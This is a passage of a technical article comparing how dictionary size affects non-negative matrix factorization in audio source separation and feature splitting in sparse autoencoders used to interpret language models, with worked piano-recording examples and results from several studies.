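# Dictionary size in audio source separation and feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

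## How sounds and model activations are broken into parts

Dictionary learning methods learn a set of patterns from data and describe each piece of data as a weighted sum of those patterns. The set is called the dictionary, each pattern is an atom, and an atom's weight in a given piece of data is its activation. The dictionary size is the number of atoms, and in most versions of the method the user must choose it before training.

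Audio engineers have had to choose a dictionary size since the early 2000s, because they use learned dictionaries for source separation, the task of recovering single instruments or voices from a mixed recording. Researchers who study the internals of language models have faced the same choice since about 2023, when using sparse autoencoders. As they enlarge the dictionary, a concept that once had a single atom can split over several, and a general atom can stop responding to cases that a more specific atom now covers. Two concepts can also end up sharing one atom. Audio engineers met similar problems many years earlier. No published work seems to compare the two fields in full, so a lesson from audio counts as tested for sparse autoencoders only if someone has run the experiment on one.

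### Spectrograms and non-negative matrix factorization

A recording is a long list of air-pressure values. To make a spectrogram, a program cuts the list into short overlapping windows and applies a Fourier transform to each, which gives the strength of every frequency in that window. The result is a matrix with a row for each frequency and a column for each window, in order of time. Most methods keep only the magnitude of each entry, or its square (the power), so no entry is negative. They set aside the phase, which records where each wave is in its cycle.

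Smaragdis and Brown (2003), in *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for Polyphonic Music Transcription*, used this method on a piano recording with 44,100 samples per second. Each window held 4,096 samples, so each column represented about 93 milliseconds of sound at 2,049 frequencies spaced about 11 Hz apart.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates such a matrix V as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries, V ≈ WH. If V has F frequencies and N moments, W is F by K and H is K by N, where K is the dictionary size. A made-up passage with two notes shows what W and H contain. The low note has its main frequency at 200 Hz and an overtone at 400 Hz, and the high note has its main frequency at 300 Hz and an overtone at 600 Hz.

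| Frequency | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Hz | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 Hz | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 400 Hz | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 Hz | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With K = 2, one column of W can be (2, 0, 1, 0), the spectrum of the low note, and the other (0, 3, 0, 1), the spectrum of the high note. The rows of H give the loudness of each note at each moment, (1, 1, 0, 0) for the low note and (0, 1, 1, 0.5) for the high one. Both notes sound at moment 2, so that column of V is the sum of the two atoms. In real recordings magnitudes add only approximately, because waves of the same frequency can partly cancel. The scale of an atom is arbitrary, since doubling a column of W and halving the matching row of H leaves the product unchanged.

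Smaragdis and Brown first demonstrated NMF on two sine tones that switched on and off at different rates. With K = 2, it separated them into two spectra and two timelines. They then used the opening of a Bach fugue, with five note events on four pitches. With K = 4, each atom held the spectrum of one pitch, and its row of H rose whenever the pianist struck that key.

The atoms look like parts of the sound because neither factor can contain negative numbers. In his lecture *Nonnegative matrix factorization and applications in audio signal processing* (2015), Févotte gives a separate reason for each factor. A non-negative column of W is a possible spectrum, so a person can read it or listen to it as a sound. With non-negative activations, one atom cannot subtract the excess from another that contains too much, so the fit favours atoms that are pieces of the whole.

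V does not directly specify the right K. In the two-note passage, K = 1 would force every moment to have the same spectrum at different volumes, which fails because moments 1 and 3 have no frequency in common. At K = 4, the fit could give each frequency its own atom and copy V into H. The reconstruction would be perfect but would give no information about the notes. Smaragdis and Brown make the same point about a dictionary with as many atoms as frequencies. The best achievable error never rises as K grows, so error alone cannot determine the right K. Counting the notes does not always work either, because this form of NMF needs every note to keep a fixed spectrum, as Smaragdis and Brown acknowledge, and the spectrum of many real sounds changes between the attack and the decay.

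### Fitting the two matrices

A program alternates between W and H because it cannot solve for both in one step. It starts from random positive numbers, improves H while holding W fixed, then improves W while holding H fixed, and repeats. The two steps are the same problem, because transposing V ≈ WH swaps the roles of W and H. With W fixed, each column of V, which represents one moment of the recording, becomes a separate small problem of finding the non-negative activations that best rebuild it.

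A popular rule for both steps multiplies each entry by a ratio. For squared error, the new activation of an atom is the old one times (the atom's overlap with the data) divided by (the atom's overlap with the current reconstruction). The overlap of two columns is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Suppose W already holds the right atoms and both activations at moment 1 start at 0.5. The low note's overlap with the data is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and its overlap with the reconstruction is 2.5, so its activation doubles to the correct value of 1. The high note has no overlap with the data at that moment, so its activation drops to zero. The ratios are non-negative, so the rule never makes an entry negative and needs no separate check on signs. Atoms that share frequencies take many rounds to settle, and different random starts can end in different factorizations.

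"Best" depends on how one measures the gap between an entry x of the spectrogram and its reconstruction y. Three measures dominate in audio:

- Squared Euclidean distance, (x − y)²/2, grows with the square of the volume, so loud parts dominate the fit.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence, x log(x/y) − x + y, grows in proportion to the volume.
- Itakura-Saito divergence, x/y − log(x/y) − 1, depends only on the ratio of x to y, so quiet parts count as much as loud ones.

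The measure of reconstruction error affects which sounds get an atom at a given K, because some measures give much more weight to large spectrogram entries. If a reconstruction falls 10% short on an entry of 100 and on an entry of 1, the Euclidean measure (half the squared error) is 50 for the first and 0.005 for the second. Kullback-Leibler gives 0.54 and 0.0054, and Itakura-Saito gives 0.0058 for both. Févotte and Idier (2011), in *Algorithms for nonnegative matrix factorization with the β-divergence*, treat all three as members of a single family and describe how the choice affects the decomposition of a piano recording. The faint hammer strikes and residual noise were recovered accurately with Itakura-Saito, but they were missing or badly degraded with the other two. Each measure also corresponds to an assumption about noise. Squared error corresponds to additive Gaussian noise, which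 could make a spectrogram entry negative, and Itakura-Saito corresponds to multiplicative noise.

The last step turns atoms back into sound. For each cell of the spectrogram, the program calculates what share of the reconstruction comes from one atom and multiplies the original mixture by that share. It then restores the phase of the mixture and inverts the Fourier transform. The shares add up to one, so the separated pieces sum to the original recording. If a source has several atoms, the program must add their shares to recover the whole source.

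### Sparse coding and overcomplete dictionaries

Sparse coding came out of neuroscience and signal processing. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned dictionaries for patches of natural images so that each patch used few atoms. The atoms resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Meanwhile, signal processing researchers were studying overcomplete dictionaries, which have more atoms than the data has dimensions.

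An overcomplete dictionary creates an ambiguity. In a plane with atoms pointing east, north and north-east, a point to the north-east equals a sum of the first two atoms, or a multiple of the third, or any of infinitely many blends. Sparse coding resolves the choice by preferring the description with the fewest active atoms. Written out, it looks for a dictionary D and activations z that make

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

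small over all data points x. The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations, known as the L1 norm, and λ sets how much sparsity matters against accuracy. Like NMF, the classical algorithms alternate: they solve for the activations of every data point with D fixed, then update D.

Interpretability researchers have a reason to want more atoms than dimensions. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers holds a vector of numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's activations, but "hidden vector" is a clearer name because atoms also have activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features (meaningful properties of its input) than a hidden vector has dimensions. It can do so if each feature has its own direction, the directions overlap slightly,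 and few features are present at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a dictionary with at most as many atoms as dimensions is too small to give each feature its own atom.

### The sparse autoencoder

Solving a fresh optimization problem for every token is too slow for the amounts of text involved. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains a small network to guess the activations instead. It has two parts:

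encoder: z = σ(Ux + b)  
decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the hidden vector x by a matrix U, adds an offset b for each atom, and applies a function σ. In the basic design, σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies these activations by the dictionary D and adds a constant c. Each atom has two vectors, a row of U used to detect it and a column of D used to reconstruct x, and training does not force the two to match.

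*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, trained its autoencoders on the sum of the reconstruction error and an L1 penalty on the activations, the same trade-off as in sparse coding. L1 stands in for the quantity researchers care about, the number of active atoms (L0). L0 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no signal from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability. Scale is arbitrary here, as it is in NMF, so the network could lower the L1 penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder column to match. Designers prevent this by fixing each column of D at length one. The penalty also biases activations downward even when an atom clearly belongs, an effect called shrinkage.

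TopK autoencoders drop the sparsity penalty. The encoder instead keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, with k chosen in advance, commonly between 32 and 150. Without the penalty, the values it keeps do not shrink. Two widely used variants relax the fixed count per token. BatchTopK fixes the total across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more atoms than others, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom.

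An SAE's dictionary size is called its width, and researchers often state it as a multiple of the length of the hidden vector. Barez and colleagues list common multiples from 2 to 16. The largest dictionaries go far beyond that range. OpenAI researchers trained one with 16 million atoms on GPT-4, and the largest for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million, of which about 12 million ever became active. Shi and colleagues warn against reading these figures as counts of the model's features, because researchers choose the width and don't know how many features the model has.

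### NMF rewritten as an autoencoder

The two methods are alike in structure as well as vocabulary. Smaragdis and Venkataramani (2016) rebuilt NMF as a two-layer network in *A Neural Network Alternative to Non-Negative Audio Models*. An encoder matrix multiplies the spectrogram, and a function makes the result non-negative, which gives the activations H. A decoder matrix W then multiplies H, and the same function is applied to give the reconstruction. They kept the activations and the output non-negative but let the weights in W be positive or negative.

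They tested the network on a piano snippet from the earlier NMF work, with five notes on four pitches. It rebuilt the spectrogram well, but its atoms had negative entries that cancelled against one another, and several atoms were active for every note. After they added an L1 penalty on H, the atoms and timelines looked like those of NMF. In this small case, sparsity had the same effect as the ban on negative weights in NMF. This is the closest thing in audio to a direct test of the step from NMF to an SAE, but it used only one short passage, and the right number of atoms was already known.

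Two years earlier, Zen, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) had tested a related network in *Monophonic Sound Source Separation by Non-negative Sparse Autoencoders*. It used one matrix for both encoder and decoder and reset negative weights to zero after each update. Instead of using an L1 term, it obtained sparsity by adjusting the response curve of each hidden unit during training. On a mixture of guitar and piano tones with K = 2, it found nearly the same spectra and timelines as NMF, with about the same reconstruction error. The two atoms and their activations summarized a spectrogram of 3.5 million numbers (513 frequencies by 6,870 moments) in fewer than 15,000. The network could also learn from a stream of data. When the input switched from bass and trumpet to guitar and piano partway through training, it adapted quickly, whereas standard NMF would have to refit old and new data together.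 SAEs also need to learn from a stream, because they train on far more text than a computer can hold as one matrix.

Later audio work does not treat sparsity as essential to this design. *Audible Networks* (Burred and Cella, 2025) uses such autoencoders to take sounds apart for composers. Its basic model clips negative weights to zero and omits the sparsity penalty, because a sparse H represents overlapping sounds poorly. Burred and Cella also note that the encoder matrix has no counterpart in NMF.

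### Where the two settings differ

Unlike spectrograms, hidden vectors contain negative numbers. Barez and colleagues therefore judge plain NMF unsuitable for language models, because shifting or splitting the data to remove the negative entries may distort its structure. The closest suitable variant is semi-NMF, which keeps the activations non-negative but lets the atoms take either sign. An SAE with a ReLU encoder has the same sign constraints, plus a sparsity penalty and a learned encoder. Its atoms can cancel one another, as they did in Smaragdis and Venkataramani's network before they added a sparsity penalty. Arguments from audio that assume parts never cancel therefore need further justification before they can be applied to SAEs.

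The two methods also obtain activations differently. NMF finds them by solving an optimization problem, which is convex when the dictionary is fixed and the measure is Euclidean or Kullback-Leibler, so every local minimum is a global minimum. An SAE computes them in a single pass through the encoder. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) considers data in which any two or more of a large set of features can be active at once, compressed into fewer dimensions under conditions where an ideal solver could recover them. It proves that an encoder made of one linear map and one simple nonlinearity cannot recover every such combination. However many scores the encoder produces, they vary in only as many independent ways as the hidden vector has dimensions, and applying a threshold to each score separately cannot undo the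 overlap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) accordingly defines an SAE as an approximation to sparse coding whose encoder may miss the best sparse description even when one exists.

The proof covers all combinations, including ones that real text may never produce, so it does not give the size of the loss in a language model. However, O'Neill and colleagues found that more powerful encoders gave more interpretable atoms on GPT-2. According to Shi and colleagues, early SAE work argued for keeping the simple encoder because the model itself may be unable to use a feature that only an iterative solver can read. Nobody had tested that argument at the time. The encoder also matters when judging dictionary size, because when an SAE atom fails to fire where it should, the dictionary may be at fault or the encoder may have missed a good use of the atom. In audio, Smaragdis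 and Venkataramani found a single encoder pass unreliable on mixtures of sounds, so they discarded the encoder after training and solved for the activations with the decoder fixed.

Audio dictionaries also tend to have fewer atoms than the data has dimensions, with tens of atoms for hundreds of frequencies, while SAEs are overcomplete by design, with more features than the activations have dimensions. Engineers often fit NMF to a single recording and don't need the atoms to work on any other, so Burred and Cella regard overfitting as desirable in this case. An SAE, however, has to describe activations from text that wasn't in its training data.

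The difference that matters most for choosing a size concerns the truth. An engineer can record two people separately, mix the recordings, separate the mixture and compare the output with the originals. The usual score is the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), which sets the energy of the true source against the energy of the errors, in decibels; higher is better. Smaragdis and Venkataramani ran a test of this kind on 32 mixtures of two speakers. They trained a dictionary for each speaker on nine sentences and mixed a tenth. Their two-layer network separated best with around 20 atoms per speaker, and a deeper version improved up to 100. Even with perfect knowledge of the sources, then, the best number of atoms was far from the number of speakers, and it changed with the model. (Deep networks trained on large collections of isolated sources have since overtaken NMF at separation, and they rely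 on the same supply of true answers.)

An audio engineer can try several values of K and keep the one with the best SDR, which is calculated using isolated recordings of the sources. No such reference exists for the concepts in a language model, so someone who trains an SAE at several widths has no true features to score them against. Researchers can instead build artificial data from a dictionary they chose and check whether an SAE finds it, as O'Neill and colleagues did with 16 features in 8 dimensions. There are also mathematical guarantees that training will recover the true dictionary, but the classical ones require atoms that overlap little, and Barez and colleagues think that strong overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

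## What audio dictionaries do when they have too few or too many atoms

Piano recordings make it easy to compare a learned dictionary with the notes played, because the score lists them all. When the dictionary has too few atoms, some notes share an atom or are missing. Extra atoms represent parts of notes or sounds that aren't in the score, and the same dictionary can have both kinds of error.

### Surplus atoms in one bar of Bach

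Smaragdis and Brown took their fugue from Keith Jarrett's recording of Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. With K = 4 on the first bar, the lowest strong peaks of the four atoms were at 194 Hz (F sharp), 205 Hz (G), 301 Hz (D) and 323 Hz (E flat). The first two peaks are neighbours on the frequency grid, so a single peak is weak evidence for a note, and they relied on the whole pattern of overtones instead.

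Above K = 4, the result depends on how the program measures error. Euclidean distance gave the least satisfactory result, spreading the energy of the loudest notes over several atoms. This is consistent with the measure's bias toward loud sounds. Suppose an overtone of magnitude 100 drifts by 5% as a note fades. An atom that doesn't follow the drift adds an error of 12.5 (half of 5²) in one spectrogram cell, while leaving out a faint sound of magnitude 4 adds only 8 (half of 4²). A spare atom can therefore reduce the error more by refining a loud note than by describing a quiet sound.

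Smaragdis and Brown offered two remedies. The first was to add a term to the loss for the overall size of H, which turned the spare atoms into faint noise but required a suitable weight for the term. The second was to switch to the Kullback-Leibler measure, which they thought was the most convenient choice for a user who does not know K. With that measure and K = 5, the extra atom had a faint, broad spectrum and a timeline of sharp spikes. They found such atoms very easy to recognise and removed them.

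### Notes that share an atom

Smaragdis and Brown expected an incomplete analysis when there are fewer atoms than notes. The two-note passage used earlier to introduce NMF is an example. Its low note had the spectrum (2, 0, 1, 0) and its high note (0, 3, 0, 1). If K = 1 and the measure is Euclidean, the best single atom is about (1.3, 3, 0.6, 1), which is the high note plus nearly two thirds of the low one. At moment 3 only the high note sounds, but the reconstruction has a magnitude of 1.1 at 200 Hz, where the recording has none. The squared error is 21% of the passage's total energy. At K = 2 it falls to zero, so a large error is a sign of this kind of merging, and adding an atom fixes it.

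In the second bar of the fugue, the dictionary had as many atoms as pitches, but one atom merged two notes and another was surplus. The bar contains ten note events on seven pitches, and Smaragdis and Brown analysed it with K = 7 and the Kullback-Leibler measure. Five atoms held one note each, a sixth held both the G below middle C and the B flat above it, and the seventh did not represent a note. Smaragdis and Brown attributed the merger to the two notes always sounding together in that bar.

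A larger K would not help separate the made-up low and high notes if they always started, faded and stopped together in the same proportion. The spectrum at every moment would then be a multiple of (2, 3, 1, 1), and one atom with that spectrum would rebuild the passage perfectly. Two atoms could also do it, but nothing in the data would make them match the two notes. The pair (2, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which splits each note between the two atoms, would fit equally well. The error is zero in every case, so it can't be used to tell whether the atoms match the notes.

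Smaragdis and Brown separated the two merged notes by adding data. When they analysed the first two bars together, the shared atom split in two because bar 1 includes the G without the B flat. Each of the nine pitches then had its own atom. They generally advised using enough music for every note to appear either alone or in several different combinations.

A single extra occurrence does not guarantee that each note gets its own atom, however. If the made-up passage also includes a moment when the low note sounds alone, one atom must be the low note, but the other can be either the high note or the whole chord, since both choices rebuild the data exactly. If it is the chord, the low-note atom is inactive whenever the two notes sound together, even though the low note is present. Only a moment when the high note sounds alone rules out every such mixture. *Itakura-Saito nonnegative matrix factorization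 and friends for music signal decomposition* (Févotte, 2012) explains geometrically that ambiguities can remain when the data does not spread widely enough through the space of non-negative vectors.

The longest test covered six bars with K = 27. Smaragdis and Brown discarded two atoms that were clearly not notes, and the remaining 25 matched the score almost perfectly. One atom combined two E flats an octave apart, and a high F sharp had no atom, possibly because it occurs only once, inside a chord. They gave no reason for the merged E flats, but notes an octave apart are hard to distinguish in a spectrum because the overtones of the higher one nearly coincide with overtones of the lower one. By this count the passage has 27 pitches, the same as the number of atoms, but two atoms went to other sounds and two pitches had no atom of their own.

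### A four-note recording at several dictionary sizes

In 2009, Févotte, Bertin and Durrieu introduced a 15-second piano recording that became a common test for dictionary size. According to Févotte and Idier, the pianist plays the recording's four notes together in the first bar and then in every possible pair. No note sounds alone, but each appears in three different pairs, so the recording meets Smaragdis and Brown's condition of varied combinations.

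Several papers have analysed it with different values of K. Févotte's 2012 lecture used eight atoms and compared two error measures. *Automatic Relevance Determination in Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the β-Divergence* (Tan and Févotte, 2011) started from 18 atoms.

| K | Error measure | Atoms found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Halfway between Kullback-Leibler and Itakura-Saito | Four notes, one atom for transients (brief sounds such as key strikes), one for residual noise | Févotte and Idier |
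| 8 | Itakura-Saito | Four notes, four atoms without a pitch | Févotte |
| 8 | Kullback-Leibler | Four notes, three atoms without a pitch, one with a pitch that nobody played | Févotte |
| 18 | Itakura-Saito | Some notes split over several atoms | Tan and Févotte |

The rows don't all use the same error measure, so this is not a controlled experiment. Still, the two Itakura-Saito rows suggest that the first atoms beyond the four notes describe other sounds in the recording, and that notes begin to split only when there are many more atoms.

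The results at K = 8 show how to spot a surplus atom. Févotte estimated each atom's pitch as a MIDI number, which counts semitones and puts middle C at 60. The true notes are 61, 65, 68 and 72. With Itakura-Saito, four atoms had exactly those pitches and the other four had none. The activations of the four note atoms reached the thousands. Those of the other four reached about 2,000, 200, 4 and 2, so the last two atoms contributed almost nothing to the sound.

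With Kullback-Leibler, the sixth atom was harder to recognize as surplus. Its estimated pitch was 56.2, exactly an octave below the estimate of 68.2 for one of the real notes, though the pianist played nothing near 56.2. Pitch estimators often err by an octave, so the atom may be a fragment of that real note, but someone without the score could easily have taken it for a fifth note.

Itakura-Saito is not always the safer choice. *Distributionally Robust and Multi-Objective Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2019) compares it with Kullback-Leibler on a piano tune with three notes. With Poisson noise added to the spectrogram, Kullback-Leibler could extract the three notes but Itakura-Saito could not. Poisson noise is what Kullback-Leibler assumes, so a failure to find the notes can result from the wrong measure as well as the wrong K.

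Studies mostly agree that six atoms suit the four-note recording. Tan and Févotte pruned their 18 atoms automatically and kept six: the four notes, the hammers hitting the strings, and the release of the sustain pedal. *Alternating Iteratively Reweighted Minimization Algorithms for Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2017) used a different pruning method and found the same six sounds, although another method in the same test kept 20 atoms. Févotte and Idier also chose six, following the 2009 study, but they described the last atom as residual noise and did not mention a pedal.

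Even at K = 6, Févotte and Idier found that the result depended on the random start, and they checked by hand that their program had separated the notes, the transients and the noise. A merged or split note in one run is therefore weak evidence about K, and repeating the fit from several starts is worthwhile before changing the dictionary size.

### Three ways one sound can spread over several atoms

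A sound can take up several atoms because the program has divided it arbitrarily, because it changes over time, or because it occurs in several versions. These cases look similar in a list of atoms, but they call for different responses.

A dictionary with too many atoms can split one note among several of them. Two identical atoms at volume 0.5 rebuild a note just as well as one atom at volume 1, and so do volumes of 0.9 and 0.1. The dictionary can also split a note by frequency, so that the low note (2, 0, 1, 0) becomes (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), with the same timeline for both. None of these splits improves the fit, so one atom can replace the pieces without loss. In real recordings the pieces differ a little, as when Smaragdis and Brown's loud notes spread across several atoms under the Euclidean measure.

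Nigam (2016), in *Single Channel Blind Dereverberation of Speech Signals*, gives an example from a short piano tune with K = 5. Two atoms became active together whenever the pianist played one particular note, and recovering the note's full sound required both. Nigam does not establish whether the two spectra were alike or contained different overtones. In either case, the sign that a note has been split between atoms is that they are active at the same times.

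An atom's spectrum is fixed, but Khlif and Sethu (2015) point out that a note has a different spectrum at its onset than while it sustains or fades. Suppose a piano note's spectrum is (2, 1, 2, 1) while the hammer thumps, then (2, 0, 1, 0), and then half that as the note fades. Under the Euclidean measure, the best single atom leaves about 7% of the energy unexplained. Two atoms, (2, 0, 1, 0) for the ringing string and (0, 1, 1, 1) for the thump, reproduce all three spectra exactly.

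The second atom is correct in this case, because a piano note has at least two parts, made in different ways, and merging them would make the description worse. Nigam found an atom in his recording that was active only when the tune moved from one note to the next. He concluded that it represented the moment the hammer strikes, when the power spreads through the whole spectrum as it does for a percussion instrument. Smaragdis and Brown did not identify their spiky fifth atom, but it also had a wide spectrum and brief activations, so it may well have represented the strike too.

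Notes can also share an atom for the same stage. In the four-note recording, a single atom covered the hammer sounds for all four notes. Giving each note its own attack atom would have brought the total to eight, before counting the pedal, so sharing one keeps the dictionary smaller. But to extract one note complete with its attack, an engineer has to divide the hammer atom among the notes according to when each was struck. *Blind Audio Source Separation with Minimum-Volume Beta-Divergence NMF* (2019) also found a hammer atom in a three-note tune, using a penalty on the dictionary that can remove surplus atoms.

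**One atom per context.** A source may have different spectra in different situations, and each spectrum can get its own atom. In the made-up chord, one atom represented the low note alone and another represented the low note sounding with the high one. The same thing happens on a larger scale with a melody instrument, because its spectrum changes with every pitch it plays. In *Majorization-minimization algorithm for smooth Itakura-Saito nonnegative matrix factorization* (2011), Févotte fitted ten atoms to a 108-second recording by Louis Armstrong and His Hot Five. His 2015 lecture assigns six of the ten to the brass, two to the accompaniment, one to the trombone and one to noise. The atoms for the lead instruments each captured parts of notes, so he had to add several together to recover the trumpet and the clarinet.

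Whether this counts as a fault depends on the purpose. Having 25 atoms for the 27 pitches of the Bach fugue is close to ideal for writing down the notes, but it splits one source into 25 pieces if the goal is to separate the piano from a violin. Virtanen (2007), in *Monaural Sound Source Separation by Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, allows for this by modelling each source as the sum of one or more atoms. The atoms then don't have to match the sources one to one, but someone has to decide which atoms belong together.

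### Unique events instead of notes

Smaragdis and Brown concluded from the merged G and B flat that "this method will not extract notes, but rather unique events", where an event is any pattern that recurs as a unit in the data. The program had no definition of a note, and the two pitches always sounded together in the one bar of music it was given, so a single atom was the right answer on that evidence. The method also extracted the hammer and pedal sounds because they recur, even though they are not notes.

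To get notes reliably, an engineer has to add knowledge of what a note is. Atoms that contain several pitches make transcription inaccurate, so *Harmonic and inharmonic nonnegative matrix factorization for polyphonic pitch transcription* builds each atom from small groups of neighbouring overtones, at the frequencies expected for a pitched sound. This method transcribed a database of piano excerpts better than standard NMF, but its atoms are a poor match for a hammer blow, which has no regular overtones.

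This makes it risky to name an atom after a concept. Suppose someone had labelled the merged atom from bar 2 "G". The label would have passed an obvious test, because the atom was active whenever the G sounded and inactive otherwise. The label "B flat" would have passed equally well. Only music with one note and not the other, such as bar 1, could show that both labels were wrong. An atom's activations on its training data can therefore match a concept exactly even when the atom does not represent that concept in isolation.

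The argument about the chord also applies to sparse autoencoders, because it does not depend on non-negative data. If two concepts are always active in the same proportion, one atom in the direction of their sum reconstructs the hidden vectors as well as two atoms would. Separating the concepts in a wider dictionary would then not improve reconstruction, though it could if some text contained one concept without the other. The argument about stages applies too. An atom that seems to represent only a fragment of a familiar concept may correspond to a real difference in the hidden vectors that has no everyday name. The piano experiments cannot show how often either happens in a language model, where concepts rarely occur together as rigidly as two notes in a single bar.

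## What sparse autoencoders do as their dictionaries grow

In the piano recordings, the first atoms beyond the number of notes described other sounds, and notes split into multiple atoms only when the dictionary had many more atoms than notes. Wider SAEs also represent new content and split existing features into finer ones, but both changes happen at the same time. Their general atoms can also fail to activate on some of the inputs they should cover, and two training runs on the same data can produce different atoms. Language models have no equivalent of a musical score that lists what they represent, so researchers compare SAEs with one another or with properties they can check in the text, such as the first letter of a word.

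### Finer atoms and missing atoms

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) recorded the outputs of the 512 neurons in a small one-layer language model 8 billion times and fitted SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms to them. In the wider dictionaries, several specific atoms often replaced a broad one, an effect they named feature splitting. For example, one dictionary had a single atom for base64, a code that writes binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. Similarly, an atom for the word "the" in mathematical writing split into atoms for "the" in different branches of mathematics.

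The closest audio counterpart to feature splitting is a source represented by a different atom in each context, as in the Louis Armstrong recording, where several atoms each held part of the lead instruments' sound. The match is loose because a trumpet's spectrum visibly changes with its pitch, whereas it is unclear whether a language model's hidden vectors contain three base64 features or one feature combined with three contexts.

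Interpretability researchers have proposed both explanations. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has many closely related features and that a small dictionary approximates a cluster of them with one atom. On this view, wider dictionaries represent the model's features more accurately. The other explanation is that an SAE combines simpler atoms into the fine ones because its sparsity penalty is lower for one active atom than for two. Under both explanations, the fine atoms would point in similar directions, so their similarity doesn't show which explanation is correct.

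Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, devised a test called stitching to see what the extra atoms in a larger dictionary contribute. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 atoms, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, whose hidden vectors have 768 dimensions. They then took one atom at a time from a larger SAE, along with its activations, and added it to the reconstruction of a smaller one. The error fell if the atom supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if the smaller dictionary already covered that content, because the combined reconstruction then counted it twice.

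An atom's direction largely predicted whether adding it to the smaller dictionary would reduce the error. Directions were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Atoms with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, and closer matches tended to increase it. By this threshold, 657 of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest, and adding them all cut the error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar atoms in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

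The remaining 879 atoms overlapped with the 768 already there, and some were finer versions of them, so the first doubling added both new content and refinement. In the four-note piano recording these came in separate stages, perhaps because it contained so few other sounds. GPT-2 showed no sign of running out of content to find. The squared error fell by 18% at the first doubling and still fell by 6% at the last, from 49,152 atoms to 98,304. Leask and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had atoms for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

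However, widening the dictionary cannot give every concept its own atom. In an SAE with a ReLU encoder, each atom is active only on one side of a flat boundary in the space of hidden vectors. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out which concepts such boundaries can pick out. A single atom can pick out a concept only if one flat boundary separates all examples of the concept from everything else. A group of atoms that must all be active together can pick out more concepts, but not those with other inputs lying between their examples.

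Suppose the hidden vectors lie on a line, with examples of a concept at −1 and 1 and something unrelated at 0. Any atom that is active at both −1 and 1 is also active at 0. To cover only the concept, the dictionary needs a separate atom for each end, so it splits the concept however many atoms it has.

Other splits have no such geometric cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one in an SAE with about 16,000 atoms for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One atom responded to tokens that begin with a lowercase l and another to tokens that begin with a capital L. A single atom could have covered both cases, because a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden vectors, did so with the same kind of single flat boundary. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this split a serious fault, since both atoms are easy to find and some users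 may want the distinction.

### Compounds of simpler atoms

Some atoms in the larger GPT-2 dictionaries each resembled several atoms in a smaller one, which suggests that they are compounds of those atoms. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an invented network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six atoms can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine atoms can have one for each combination, such as "blue square". This description is sparser because only one atom is active at a time, but the three extra atoms add no information.

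To look for compounds in a real dictionary, they trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. It rebuilt each vector from about four of its own 2,304 atoms. An atom for Albert Einstein, for example, split into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. To check the pieces, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of them and asked which of five atoms they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's atoms also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

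This favours the view that splitting produces compounds, but it doesn't rule out the other view. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the pieces leave out a large part of what distinguishes the fine atoms. Some pieces also look more like associations than components. The atom for the Android operating system, for instance, broke into pieces for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

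The atom that merged a G and a B flat in the Bach fugue was also a compound, but it formed only because the two notes always sounded together, and adding more music separated them. An SAE can form a "blue square" atom even if its training text contains many blue circles and red squares, because a large dictionary has room for the compound and using one atom instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. More varied data should therefore help less with compounds in SAEs than it did with the merged notes, though this is inferred from how the methods work and has not been shown by experiment.

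### Gaps in general atoms

In the most troublesome form of splitting, a general atom remains but becomes unreliable. Chanin and colleagues showed this by asking Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word, a task whose answers are easy to check. They prompted the model with lines such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the hidden vector at the word being asked about. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on these vectors and looked for the SAE atom most closely aligned with the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 atoms.

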